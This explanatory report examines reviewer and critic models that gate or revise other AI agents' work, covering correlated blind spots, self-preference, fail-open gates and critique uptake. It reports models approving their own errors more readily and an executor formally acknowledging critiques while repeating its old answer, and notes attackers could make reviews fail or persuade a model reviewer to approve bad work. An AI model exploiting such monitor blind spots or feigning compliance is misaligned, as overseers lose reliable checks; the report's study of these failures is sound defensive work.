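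One of the programming problems shows the difference, though here the judge was the one that failed at first. The task was to build a tree with n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to a given number. The submitted program assumed that the total could be as low as n, but the minimum is 2n − 1. Without a critic, the judge traced the examples in the problem statement and one trivial case, and approved the program. With a critic arguing for the correct minimum, the judge worked through a three-node tree. The total there is at least 3 + 1 + 1 = 5, so the program should have refused a request for 3.

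The percentages are less decisive than they look. Claude Opus assigned the labels, and no person checked a sample of them. It used different questionnaires for correct and incorrect verdicts, so it could have labeled a transcript as showing inherited framing because the questionnaire indicated that the verdict was wrong. The labels also can't show that working the result out again caused the better verdicts, since this may be easier for a critic on problems it can already solve.

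Zhang and Shrestha provide firmer evidence, because they knew what each reviewer would have answered alone. They paired 12 open models in 48 combinations and had the models in each pair review each other's answers to questions in mathematics, general knowledge, code and reasoning. Each reviewer read the full solution and returned its own final answer, so the reviewers were not critique-only.

When a reviewer had answered a question correctly alone and then read the author's wrong solution, it gave the right answer only 40% of the time if it was the stronger model of the pair, and 17% if it was the weaker. Reviewers that saw their own correct solution instead kept their answer more than 90% of the time, so answering twice does not fully explain the drop.

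Telling the reviewer to commit to its own answer before judging the other one did not solve the problem. The reviewer could already see the other solution, and it kept only 55% of its correct answers, compared with 61% under the standard prompt on the same questions. The models were small by current standards (3 to 72 billion parameters) and mostly ran without extended reasoning. When Zhang and Shrestha enabled it for one model in two mathematics comparisons, accuracy after review was still about three points below what the reviewer achieved alone.

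A developer can avoid this influence by having the second model answer before it sees the first model's work. Zhang and Shrestha tried this, using a small statistical classifier to choose between the two answers based on each model's confidence and the length of its answer. This was 4.2 points more accurate than having the stronger model review the weaker one, and 2.7 points more accurate than having the weaker model review the stronger one, at a lower cost. The classifier needed training questions with known answers. Choosing the more confident answer without a classifier was 3.7 points less accurate than using the stronger model alone.

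### When the same model answers again

Hiding the draft helps much less if the reviewer is the same model. In *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), six open models answered questions about medical images and then checked their answers in new sessions. They accepted 71.0% of the wrong answers on average. When a model answered the question again without seeing its earlier wrong answer, it gave the same or a compatible wrong answer 79.0% of the time. It misread the image in the same way even though it had no earlier reasoning to copy.

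Jin and colleagues got better results by changing what the model had to check. The model first answers again without seeing the draft. If the two answers differ, it turns the disagreement into a narrow question about the image, such as which side an abnormality is on. A new session, given only the image and that question, records what is there. The program then brings back the two answers in random order, and the model decides which one the observation supports. With this method, the model accepted wrong answers 14.6 percentage points less often than with the best method that only hid the draft.

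In an early version of the check, the model withdrew its approval from 23.9% of the wrong answers it had accepted, but also from 12.1% of the correct ones. The procedure starts from a disagreement between two answers by the same model, so it is unlikely to catch a mistake that the model makes in both.

### Errors that different models share

A reviewer model from another company should help only if it makes different mistakes from the agent it reviews. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models make the same mistakes. On one public leaderboard, with 71 models and about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time. Random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models, the figure was 42%, against 13% by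 chance.

Models from the same company or with the same architecture had more errors in common. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. When Kim and colleagues used some models' answers to grade others, the graders overstated the accuracy of weaker models, because a grader marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have given the same one.

Agreement was even stronger in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), where models that failed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions and the best single model on 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4%. A panel of reviewers that votes on a draft would also sometimes outvote a reviewer that is right.

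Multiple-choice questions may exaggerate the problem, since they offer every model the same tempting wrong options. But reviewers of free text also miss some of the same errors. In *HALLMARK*, the test of citation checkers, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3-235B disagreed about many entries, yet both missed the same 30 invented ones. The researchers suggest that catching these may require looking them up in a database.

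*Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) works out what such shared blind spots do to a chain of reviewers. Let c be the share of drafts that are correct at the start and b the share of errors that no reviewer in the chain can ever catch. Even with an unlimited number of reviewers that never reject a correct draft, the share of delivered drafts that are correct cannot exceed

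c / (c + (1 − c) × b)

Suppose 80 of 100 drafts are correct and the reviewers cannot detect 5 of the 20 errors. They can remove at most the other 15, which leaves 80 correct drafts out of 85, or about 94%. Adding another reviewer of the same kind would not improve on that, but adding a test runner or database search that catches even one of the remaining five errors would.

### Whether models favour their own work

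A model can approve its own mistakes because it makes the same errors when it reviews. It might also favor its own way of writing or reasoning. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), Panickssery, Bowman and Feng reported that models acting as evaluators recognized their own output and favored it.

In a stricter test by Jin and colleagues, six models each judged wrong answers from all six, in a new session and without being told which model had produced them. The analysis adjusted for some models approving almost anything and for some errors being more convincing than others. All six models were still more likely to accept their own errors, with odds between 2.32 and 8.53 times as high. At those ratios, a model that accepts half of another model's comparable errors would accept about 70 to 90% of its own. The models were small and worked on medical images, a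 field where Jin and colleagues found verification especially unreliable.

The result is a reason to doubt that a new session is a remedy, because these models saw neither an earlier conversation nor a label naming the author. Knowing the author may also matter. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* cites a 2025 experiment by Tsui in which 14 open models missed an average of 64.5% of their own errors but caught the same errors when they came from outside.

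Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, looked at the same question across 37 models and nine sets of problems. They measured how much a system gains if it keeps asking for new solutions until the reviewer accepts one:

gain = share of accepted solutions that are correct − share of all solutions that are correct

If 60% of an agent's solutions are correct, and 75% of the solutions the reviewer accepts are correct, the gain is 15 percentage points. Gains were largest when the reviewer came from another model family and smallest when a model reviewed itself. Reviewers accepted more wrong answers when their own solutions more closely resembled those of the agent they reviewed.

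Training a model to reason made it worse at reviewing its own work but better at reviewing work by other model families. Lu and colleagues suggest that reasoning models already check their work while solving a problem. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of solutions by Qwen3 and 73% by DeepSeek's models, but in 1 to 2% of those by the older Llama3 and Qwen2.5. An error that survives the first check will often survive a second one by the same model.

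Self-review can also reject too much. In 2026, Tanveer found that a model rejected 35% of its own correct olympiad answers, while a reviewer from another family rejected only 2%. This doesn't contradict Jin and colleagues, who counted wrong answers, because a model could be too harsh on its own correct answers and still pass more of its own errors than of other models'. Tanveer also didn't have the model review another model's solutions, so it might have been just as harsh on those.

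### Whether the reviewer needs to be different or just better

GitHub uses a critic from another model family, but a different model can be a worse reviewer. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 write and review solutions to 116 programming problems, without letting the reviewer run tests.

| Author | No review | Review by the same model | Review by the other model |
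|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 84.5% | 89.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |

*Share of problems solved.*

Using a different model as the reviewer does not guarantee better work. GPT-5.5's reviews made Claude's work worse. Claude's reviews improved GPT-5.5's work, but the pair still solved slightly fewer problems than Claude did alone, so a developer who could afford Claude as a reviewer would have done as well to let it write the code. Zhang and Shrestha found that review beat the stronger model alone in only 9 of 96 cases.

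Using a different model as the reviewer does seem to help in itself, even apart from any advantage in ability. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (Gorbett and Jana, 2026) fed one model's answer to a second model and measured how low a probability the second model assigned to each word, without asking it for a review. On a broad set of multiple-choice questions, this signal ranked a wrong answer as more suspicious than a correct one 73% of the time, compared with 59% for the first model's own uncertainty and 50% for guessing. How much better the second model was at the questions had no detectable effect. For one pair of models of the same size, the figure was 90%.

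The advantage was less consistent on other tasks. When the models answered trivia questions with a reference text provided, the first model's own uncertainty was sometimes the better indicator. The models were again small, with at most 8 billion parameters.

The best-supported way to make a reviewer independent is therefore to use a different model and have it produce its own answer before it sees the draft. Zhang and Shrestha measured the benefit of this combination directly, though only on tasks with answers that a program can check. The evidence is also good for using another model family when the reviewer just accepts or rejects an answer, since Lu and colleagues and Jin and colleagues reached similar results by different methods. Most reviewer agents instead write reviews of longer work. A different model may plausibly help there too, but this is unproven because the gain Song found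 could have come from using a stronger reviewer.

Running the reviewer in a new session has the weakest evidence behind it. It is still a sensible default because it adds little overhead and keeps a long conversation out of the reviewer's input, but these experiments give no reason to treat its review as a second opinion.

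## What an accept-or-reject filter lets through

Even a fairly independent reviewer accepts some wrong drafts and rejects some correct ones. How much those mistakes matter depends on how often the child agent is wrong and on whether the orchestrator withholds a rejected draft or sends it back for revision.

### The arithmetic of gates and revise loops

Let p be the share of the child agent's drafts that are wrong, r the reviewer's recall and f its false-rejection rate. A gate delivers the wrong drafts that the reviewer misses and the correct drafts that it accepts:

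share delivered = p(1 − r) + (1 − p)(1 − f)

error rate among delivered drafts = p(1 − r) / share delivered

In the earlier example, 20 of 100 drafts were wrong, and the reviewer had 75% recall and a 10% false-rejection rate. An accept-or-reject filter using that reviewer lets through 77 drafts, 5 of them wrong, so the error rate falls from 20% to 6.5%. The filter also rejects 8 correct drafts.

By this formula, a gate lowers the error rate whenever r is greater than f, which is easy to achieve because the reviewer only has to do better than random rejection. A reviewer that rejected half of all drafts at random would have r equal to f, and would deliver half as much work at the same error rate. A lower error rate may still not be worth the correct work the gate withholds.

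For a revise loop with one round, the sum is simpler:

final accuracy = initial accuracy + repairs − damages

Repairs and damages here are shares of all drafts. Recall and false rejections affect the result only indirectly, because a rejection changes the result only if the child agent then turns a wrong answer into a right one or a right one into a wrong one.

### The same reviewers as gates and in a revise loop

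The counts for both calculations come from Tanveer's olympiad experiment. The child agent, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, solved each of 100 problems once and got 52 right. Every answer was a plain number, so a program could grade the solutions by exact match. Three reviewers then judged the same 100 solutions. One was Flash-Lite itself, one was gpt-oss-20b, a mid-tier model from another family, and one was Llama-3.1-8B, a weak model that could solve almost none of the problems.

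| | No review | Same model | Mid-tier model, other family | Weak model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers rejected (of 48) | – | 41 (85%) | 27 (56%) | 2 (4%) |
| Correct answers rejected (of 52) | – | 18 (35%) | 1 (2%) | 0 |
| Repairs | – | 9 | 12 | 0 |
| Damages | – | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Correct answers at the end | 52 | 58 | 64 | 52 |
| Tokens per problem | 668 | 2,207 | 3,511 | 1,353 |

The experiment used reviewers only in a revise loop, where the reviewer from the other model family did best. This report used the paper's counts to calculate how each reviewer would perform as an accept-or-reject filter. Self-review would pass 41 answers, 7 of them wrong (17%). The cross-family reviewer would pass 72, with 21 wrong (29%), and the weak model would pass 98, with 46 wrong (47%).

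So the better reviewer depends on what the orchestrator does with the verdict. As a gate, self-review stops 14 more wrong answers than the cross-family reviewer and withholds 17 more correct ones. That is a good trade for anyone who thinks a wrong answer is more than about 1.2 times as bad as no answer. In the revise loop, the extra rejections bought very little. Self-review's 41 justified rejections led to 9 repairs, while the other reviewer's 27 led to 12. (Why a child agent so often fails to act on a valid critique is the subject of the next section.)

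The ranking in the revise loop is less certain than it looks in the table. The cross-family reviewer's 12-point gain over no review is statistically significant (p = 0.0005), but self-review's 6-point gain is not (p = 0.146), and neither is the difference between the two (p = 0.238). The difference in false rejections is very unlikely to be due to chance. The two used about the same number of extra tokens per additional correct answer, roughly 24,000 for the cross-family reviewer and 26,000 for self-review. The weak reviewer doubled token use without changing any final answers.

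These results all come from one child agent and one prompt, and the reviewers saw only the last 2,000 characters of each solution. Other reviewers have quite different error rates. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of such measurements, cites a language model that accepted 33.6% of wrong answers to competition mathematics problems and rejected 16.2% of correct ones. It also cites a specialised scoring model that accepted only 2.0% of artificially corrupted answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. The previous section also showed that self-review isn't always strict.

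The orchestrator could instead ask for new answers until the reviewer accepts one, as in the measure of gain described earlier. If every problem is equally hard, Tanveer's counts imply that final accuracy would then be 83% with self-review and 71% with the cross-family reviewer. Lu and colleagues tested this kind of estimate on 144 pairs of models and found that it predicted the real gains better with a limit of ten attempts than with a limit of three.

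Averages don't show what happens on the hardest problems, though. *Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) points out that the chance of a false acceptance grows with repeated attempts. Suppose the child agent cannot solve a problem at all, and each wrong answer independently has a 7-in-48 chance of being accepted, the rate under self-review. After five attempts, the chance that a wrong answer has been accepted is 1 − (41/48)⁵, or about 55%. With the cross-family reviewer, it is 94%. An orchestrator that retries therefore needs a low limit on attempts and must be able to return no answer.

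### When errors are rare

Tanveer's child agent was wrong almost half the time, which is far worse than most people would accept from a working product. As an earlier example showed, precision falls when the child agent makes fewer errors. In general:

precision = pr / [pr + (1 − p)f]

Suppose a better child agent produces 1,000 outputs, only 20 of them wrong, and the reviewers still reject wrong and correct outputs at the same rates. Self-review would reject about 17 wrong outputs and 339 correct ones, so about 5% of its rejections would be justified. The cross-family reviewer would reject about 11 wrong outputs and 19 correct ones, so about 37% of its rejections would be justified.

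The second figure is based on a single false rejection among 52 correct answers. The precision would be 23% with two false rejections and 100% with none.

Used as gates, both reviewers would still lower the error rate, from 2% to about 0.45% with self-review and about 0.9% with the cross-family reviewer. But self-review would now withhold about 320 more correct outputs than the cross-family reviewer to stop 6 more wrong ones. It is the better choice only if a wrong output is at least about 55 times as bad as a missing one, compared with 1.2 times before.

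The revise loop does worse. Self-review repaired 9 of 48 wrong answers and damaged 3 of 52 correct ones. At those rates, 1,000 outputs with 20 errors would see about 4 repairs and 57 damages, and accuracy would fall from 98% to about 93%. The loop raises accuracy only when more than about 24% of first drafts are wrong. That threshold is imprecise because it rests on only three damaged answers, but Huang and colleagues also found that self-correction lowered GPT-4's already high score on school mathematics. A developer who tests a revise loop only on hard problems could easily miss the harm it does when few first drafts are wrong.

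In *HALLMARK*, a test of citation checkers, the share of real citations wrongly flagged ranged from 4% to 70% across 13 checkers. The researchers consider it realistic that 2% of a conference's citations are invented. At that rate, only about 16% of the flags from Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most precise checker, would be right, and it missed more than half of the invented citations in the test. DeepSeek-V3.2 caught 91% of them, but fewer than one in 35 of its flags would be right at the same 2% rate.

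A different base rate would change all these percentages without changing which checker is most precise. The formula can be rearranged to show why:

justified rejections / false rejections = [p / (1 − p)] × (r / f)

The first factor depends on the child agent and the second on the reviewer. When errors are rare, halving the false-rejection rate raises precision as much as doubling recall, and a reviewer that already catches more than half of the errors cannot double its recall.

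Both r and f may change when the work changes. In *HALLMARK*, the share of real citations that GPT-5.1 wrongly flagged rose from 41% to 76% on papers published after its training data ended, because it tended to flag whatever it didn't recognise. A stronger child agent makes errors that are harder to detect, according to research cited in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*. A reviewer's recall is therefore probably lower on a stronger agent's mistakes than on a weaker agent's.

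Measured recall also depends on which errors the tester thought of. Bhardwaj and colleagues built a set of gates from ordinary program checks and repaired them until they accepted none of 209 deliberately spoiled outputs. They then spoiled the outputs in new ways without changing the gates, and 23.3% got through. With language models, one run may not be enough to measure recall, even on a fixed set of errors. In Song's experiment, three runs of the same Claude review matched 56, 37 and 29 of the 150 planted errors.

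False rejections are easier to overlook in a product, since nobody sees the work that a filter withholds. Sonar describes a filter called the Judge, which screens comments from its code-review product Gitar before they reach developers. An audit found that the Judge was dropping comments at more than twice the intended rate. One cause was a rule against empty acknowledgements, which also removed detailed technical replies that began with a word like "Exactly!".

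### When the verdict cannot be read

The formulas assume that every review ends in a verdict, but some don't. Even after Tanveer shortened the reviewers' input, the provider's usage limit cut off 16 (16%) of the cross-family reviews, and the program counted them all as acceptances. The reviewer's recall of 56% is therefore a lower bound.

The paper doesn't report how many of those 16 answers were wrong. If 8 were, about the same proportion as in the whole set, the reviewer caught 27 of the 40 wrong answers it judged, or 68%. A gate that withheld the 16 unjudged answers would then deliver 56 answers with 13 wrong (23%), instead of 72 with 21 wrong (29%). The share of delivered answers that were wrong would still be higher than with self-review unless at least 12 of the 16 were wrong.

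Sometimes the reviewer fails to return a readable verdict. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) had models compare pairs of answers, explain their reasoning and then give a verdict. About 24% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's verdicts were unreadable because its output reached the length limit first. Ayyagari attributes this to the model repeating itself endlessly, a fault made more likely by an unusually small allowance for reasoning. Requiring a fixed output format with a separate field for the verdict almost eliminated the problem. The explanation still came first, so the model could reason before it decided.

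Since no format prevents every timeout, the orchestrator also needs a rule for missing verdicts. A gate fails open if it delivers the work without a verdict and fails closed if it withholds the work. LiteLLM is a program that routes requests to language models, and its guide *LLM-as-a-Judge* describes a gate that fails open. A reviewer scores each response from 0 to 100, and the gate blocks responses that score below a threshold (80 by default). If the review fails or LiteLLM can't parse the verdict, LiteLLM logs a warning and delivers the response. Sonar's Judge also fails open, because the company would rather post an imperfect comment than silently lose a useful one.

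If a reviewer has a recall of 90% and a false-rejection rate of 5%, and 16% of its verdicts are missing for reasons unrelated to the quality of the work, accepting work when the verdict is missing (failing open) lowers the effective recall to 76%. Rejecting it (failing closed) raises recall slightly, to 92%, but quadruples the false-rejection rate to 20%. Failing open makes sense for comments on code, where a bad comment wastes a few seconds, but much less sense for a gate meant to stop something dangerous, particularly if an attacker can cause the review to fail.

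The program can record a missing verdict as a third outcome instead of counting it as an acceptance or a rejection. OpenAI's *Auto-review*, which documents the reviewer in the coding agent Codex, says that timeouts appear separately from denials and that the agent is told a timeout alone does not prove an action unsafe. The orchestrator could then run the review again or ask a person.

Bhardwaj and colleagues give their gates three verdicts: pass, reject and incapacity. It can be hard to tell which failures count as incapacity. Suppose a gate has to check a data file and can't parse it. If the child agent wrote the file, the gate should reject it and let the agent try again. If the file is the gate's own reference data, another attempt can't help, and the run should stop. The error looks the same in both cases, so the verdict depends on who was responsible for the file, which the developer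 declares before the run.

They learned this after 24 of their own checkers reported being unable to judge when the child agent's file was empty or malformed. As a result, 84 of 233 deliberately spoiled outputs were marked "not judged" and left out of the error count, and the gates' record on the rest looked perfect. A developer who leaves failed reviews out of a reviewer's statistics can make the same mistake.

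A clear verdict can also be uninformative. One gate was supposed to catch invented legal citations, but it built its search pattern from its list of genuine cases. The pattern didn't match a fabricated case from a law report that wasn't on the list, so the gate passed the document.

### What a second reviewer adds

Suppose the orchestrator delivers a draft only if two reviewers both accept it. If their mistakes are independent, the shares of wrong and correct drafts that get through are

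wrong drafts accepted = (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂)

correct drafts accepted = (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂)

Two reviewers that each catch 70% of errors would together catch 91%. If each also rejects 10% of correct drafts, together they would reject 19%.

Reviewers often miss the same errors, as the previous section explained, and this shrinks the gain. If each reviewer accepts a share a of wrong drafts, and the correlation between their verdicts on those drafts is ρ, both accept a wrong draft with probability

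a² + ρa(1 − a)

*Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* works through a case where half the drafts are wrong, each reviewer accepts 30% of the wrong ones, and no reviewer rejects a correct one.

| Reviewers that must all accept | Wrong among delivered drafts, independent errors | Wrong among delivered drafts, correlation 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.1% | 23.1% |
| 2 | 8.3% | 13.3% |
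| 3 | 2.6% | 8.7% |
| 5 | 0.24% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 0.0006% | 1.8% |

The second reviewer has a harder job than the first because the only errors it sees are those the first reviewer missed. With a correlation of 0.3, it accepts 51% of those, compared with 30% of wrong drafts in general. The errors that reach the third and fourth reviewers are even harder to catch. Assuming the reviewers are independent underestimates the error rate modestly with two reviewers, but twentyfold with five.

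These numbers come from a mathematical model. For measurements there is Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, who asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39. A standard formula from survey statistics converts this into a number of independent votes:

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

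All nine models agreed on 319 of the 1,000 items, and they were wrong on 9.1% of those. If their errors had been independent, they would have been wrong on about 0.02%. Some of the disagreement is a matter of opinion, since the "right" answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen. But even on items where at least 80% of the people agreed, the nine models were equivalent to only 2.7 independent votes. It is unknown whether reviewers' errors overlap as much on code or long documents.

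Running the same reviewer a second time should add even less. Ayyagari ran four judges ten times each on identical inputs at temperature zero. Two runs disagreed on 0.1% to 10% of comparisons, depending on the judge and the test, so a second run would mostly repeat the first one's mistakes.

How much a second reviewer helps depends on how many wrong answers both reviewers accept. Of Tanveer's two better reviewers, self-review accepted 7 wrong answers and the cross-family reviewer accepted 21. If both had to accept an answer, about 3 wrong answers would get through if their errors were independent, but the published counts allow anything from 0 to 7. At 7, the cross-family reviewer would catch none of the wrong answers that self-review accepted. Self-review also rejected the one correct answer that the cross-family reviewer rejected, so the pair would still deliver 34 correct answers, the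 same as self-review alone.

Usually, each new reviewer also rejects some correct drafts that the others accepted. In a second example from *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, reviewers accept 67% of correct drafts and 30% of wrong ones on average, but some drafts of each kind are more likely to be accepted than others. The share of delivered drafts that are correct rises from 69% with one reviewer to 79% with five, then falls to 62% with twenty. Even with five reviewers, the best case here, only about 18% of correct drafts get past them all.

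Groups of reviewers designed to have different blind spots catch more errors, though fewer than they would if those blind spots were fully independent. In *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026), a group of four that rejected an output if any member objected cut the blind-spot rate (the share of wrong outputs accepted) from 0.76 to 0.40. In theory, four independent blind spots would have cut it to about 0.24. The group needed four calls per query. Random audits with a perfect checker used fewer resources but helped less, because most of them checked outputs that the ordinary reviewer could already judge.

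A model can also be added to a programmed check without letting more errors through, provided that both must accept. Bhardwaj and colleagues prove that the model can then only add rejections, however bad it is. An attacker who persuades the model to approve bad work gains nothing if the program still rejects it. The drawback is extra false rejections, and one way to limit them is to send the model only the cases that the program can't decide.

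*HALLMARK* tested that arrangement with a program that looks up citations in databases and marks each one verified, hallucinated or uncertain. GPT-5.1 then examined only the uncertain ones. Together they caught 97.4% of invented citations and wrongly flagged 3.9% of real ones. When GPT-5.1 judged every citation itself and could call the same program as a tool, it caught 98.0% but wrongly flagged 47.0%. The researchers developed the program alongside the test, so they treat its results as an upper bound. If 2% of citations were invented, about a third of the first arrangement's flags would be correct, compared with about 4% of the second's.

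## Whether the reviewed agent acts on the critique

A reviewer can reject the right drafts for the right reasons without changing the results of a revise loop, because the child agent has to fix the drafts. In Tanveer's olympiad experiment, the child agent repaired only 9 of the 41 wrong answers that self-review rejected. Ignoring the reviewer sometimes helped, since the child agent kept its correct answer after 15 of the 18 false rejections.

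Before a wrong draft becomes a right one, the reviewer has to reject it (detection), the child agent has to change its answer (uptake), and the new answer has to be correct (repair). The share of all drafts that a revise loop repairs is therefore

repairs = p × r × u × s

where p and r are again the share of wrong drafts and the reviewer's recall, u is the uptake and s is the share of changed answers that are correct. If u or s is close to zero, even a loop with a perfect reviewer repairs almost nothing.

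### One model in a pipeline and in a discussion

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Precise but Uncoupled*, measured each of these steps on 4,181 competition mathematics problems from a collection called Omni-MATH. One model, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, filled every role in four arrangements:

- The model answered once.
- A single agent answered and could try again after a failure.
- In a pipeline, a planner outlined an approach, an executor wrote the answer, and a reviewer either approved it or sent it back with a diagnosis and an instruction.
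- In a peer discussion, three copies of the model worked on a shared answer. Any of them could propose a correction, and the group submitted the answer only when all three approved.

Another copy of the model compared each submission with the known solution. In every arrangement except the first, the agents received a hint that did not reveal the answer when a submission failed, and they could submit up to three times. Few users have an answer key, so accuracy on the first submission is a better measure of what review can do by itself.

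| | One answer | Single agent with retries | Pipeline | Peer discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on first submission | 56.8% | 57.4% | 72.8% | 78.6% |
| Correct after up to three submissions | 56.8% | 78.8% | 85.2% | 89.2% |
| Tokens per problem | 18,385 | 48,123 | 400,351 | 616,499 |

The gains over the single agent came mostly on hard problems. On the two easiest of ten difficulty levels, neither arrangement added more than about 2 points to final accuracy. On levels 6 to 9, the pipeline added about 10 to 16 points and the discussion about 14 to 20.

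Both arrangements used roughly 5.5 million more tokens than the single agent for each additional problem they solved. Yang and colleagues did not compare either arrangement with a majority vote over independent answers, a simpler method that beat debate in Huang and colleagues' experiments.

The discussion solved more problems even though its objections were less precise.

| | Pipeline | Peer discussion |
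|---|---|---|
| Precision of objections | 86.1% | 64.4% |
| Recall | 75.4% | 87.2% |
| Valid objections after which the answer changed (uptake) | 33.6% | 93.5% |
| Changed answers that were correct | 15.1% | 30.6% |
| Valid objections that led to a repair | 5.1% | 28.6% |
| Correct answers that survived a false objection | 92.1% | 70.8% |

In the earlier example, 20 of 100 drafts are wrong and the reviewer rejects 15 of those 20. At the pipeline's rates, fewer than one of those 15 would become a correct answer. Even if the reviewer rejected all 20, only about one would. At the discussion's rates, about four of the original 15 would become correct answers.

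Most of that difference comes from how often a valid objection led to a changed answer. This happened 2.8 times as often in the discussion as in the pipeline, and the discussion's changed answers were twice as likely to be correct.

Agents in the discussion also acted on many more bad objections. The published rates imply that objections were followed by about 270 repairs and 70 damages in the pipeline, compared with about 1,490 repairs and 840 damages in the discussion.

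Uptake of the critique probably explains only part of the discussion's lead in accuracy over the pipeline. Answers also changed without a valid objection. When Yang and colleagues counted every change between the first and last answer in an attempt, they found similar net gains of 5.8 points in the pipeline and 6.7 in the discussion. The discussion may have started from better answers, since all three peers could suggest one before the group settled on a candidate.

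The two arrangements also handle a critique differently. In the pipeline, the executor receives the critique in a separate advice field and can write its next answer without using it. In the discussion, a correction can replace the shared answer, and the peers then vote on the new version. The uptake figures therefore depend partly on the rules of each arrangement, as well as on how readily the model accepts criticism.

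In one pipeline run, the problem asked for the largest starting value that keeps a sequence from growing without limit. The executor answered 1. The reviewer correctly objected that slightly larger values also work and proposed √(1 + 2⁻²⁰¹⁹), but the program submitted 1 anyway. The pipeline allows only two rounds per attempt, so the objection may have come too late for the executor to use. Submitting the reviewer's value would also have been wrong, because the correct answer, 1 + 2⁻²⁰²⁰, is very slightly larger.

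High uptake does not guarantee a better result. In a smaller test on 835 problems, with Google's Gemma 3 in the working roles, uptake was 9.2% in the pipeline and 74.2% in the discussion. Yet the pipeline solved 65.6% of the problems, while the discussion solved 58.7%, fewer than the single agent's 60.5%.

### Two attempts to raise uptake

Yang and colleagues then changed how the critique reached the pipeline's executor, but kept the model, the reviewer and the number of rounds the same.

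In the first variant, the executor had to begin with a sentence such as "I acknowledge that the reviewer noted ...". Uptake fell from 33.6% to 17.5% or 20.0% (the paper gives both figures), and final accuracy fell from 85.2% to 82.5%. The executor could comply by writing the sentence and then repeating its old answer.

In the second variant, the program put the critique in the executor's main working context, next to the current answer. Final accuracy rose to 86.3%. Uptake was 22.7% or 24.7%, higher than with the forced acknowledgement but lower than with the plain pipeline.

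It is therefore hard to attribute the extra point of accuracy over the plain pipeline to uptake. Yang and colleagues suggest that the second variant solved or simplified some problems before the stage where uptake is measured. The remaining cases would then have been harder, which could lower measured uptake even if the executor was using critiques better.

### When the new answer is also wrong

*Detection Without Correction* (Nilayam, Ramanna and Tumbade, 2026) focuses on what happens after an agent decides to change an answer. It measures the detection rate, which is how often an agent changes the answer it starts from, and the conditional miscorrection rate, which is how often the changed answer is wrong.

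The name "detection" overstates what the first measure shows, because the experiments had no separate reviewer to flag errors. In some experiments, three agents debated over five rounds, while in others a single model reviewed its own answer once. An agent might change its answer because it had found an error, because another agent disagreed, or by chance.

The researchers tested five models, ranging from a one-billion-parameter Llama model to GPT-4.1, on four question sets covering school mathematics, harder competition mathematics, graduate-level science and the AIME mathematics contest. They did not test every model on every set, and 14 combinations of model, question set and method produced enough changes to analyse.

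The detection rate varied from about 1% to 22%. In all 14 combinations, more than half of the changed answers were wrong, ranging from 53% when Gemini 2.5 Flash debated science questions to 94% when the small Llama model debated school mathematics.

Accuracy can rise even when most changed answers are wrong, because replacing one wrong answer with another leaves accuracy the same, and only replacing a correct answer with a wrong one lowers it. Nilayam and colleagues conclude that extra agents or rounds cannot improve expected accuracy while most changed answers are wrong, but this does not follow. In their AIME debates, 84% of GPT-4.1's changed answers were wrong, but accuracy still rose from 36.7% to 45.2%.

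Their figures also mix miscorrection with damage. They say that fewer than 2% of changes started from a correct answer, but this conflicts with another of their results. When GPT-4.1 reviewed its own answers to the science questions, about 34% of its changes ended in a correct answer, yet accuracy fell by two points. The model must therefore have damaged at least about as many answers as it repaired, which means roughly a third or more of its changes started from a correct answer.

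Revision looks far more successful in *ActuBench* (Schmidt, 2026), which describes a system that writes exam questions for actuaries. Claude Sonnet 4.6 drafted each question with its answer, and OpenAI's o3 checked the draft for factual errors, ambiguity and missing assumptions. o3 flagged about three in five drafts. Claude then revised each flagged draft once, using o3's list of faults, and about three-quarters of the revised drafts passed a second check. About one in six of all the questions still failed, and Schmidt kept these with a failure label.

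The model o3 also did the second check, and Schmidt reports no check by a human expert. The three-quarters figure therefore measures how often Claude satisfied the reviewer, which may differ from how often the question became sound. The revisions had some effect, since only about two in five first drafts had passed. But if o3 missed a mistake in both checks, the question would still count as repaired.

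The task also allows more ways to fix a mistake than an olympiad problem does. A question writer can fix an ambiguity by adding an assumption, or avoid a difficulty by changing the question. An agent solving a problem has to find the one correct answer, and a critique can show that its first answer was wrong without helping it much to find the right one.

### When the agent follows a bad critic

Low uptake is a fault only if the critique is worth following. Du, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Critic Can Hurt*, studied a system in which the critic's advice determined the next step. The task was to find the best of 96 machine-learning setups for a table of data while trying only eight. After each trial, a language model read the scores so far, then commented on them and named the next setup in a single call, so there was no separate agent that could ignore bad advice.

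With Llama-3.1-8B as the critic, the guided search did worse on seven of eight datasets than a search that chose options at random. The measure was AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The typical gap was about 0.03. The largest was on a dataset called Adult, where random search reached 0.93 and the guided search 0.68. In one Adult run, the critic kept praising an option it had found early on while proposing steadily worse ones.

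The program always kept the best option found so far:

best after round t = the higher of (best after round t − 1, score in round t)

This value can never fall, so a bad suggestion late in the search cannot spoil a good result from an earlier round. Bad suggestions still use up trials, though. Random search did better on Adult because it spread its eight trials more widely.

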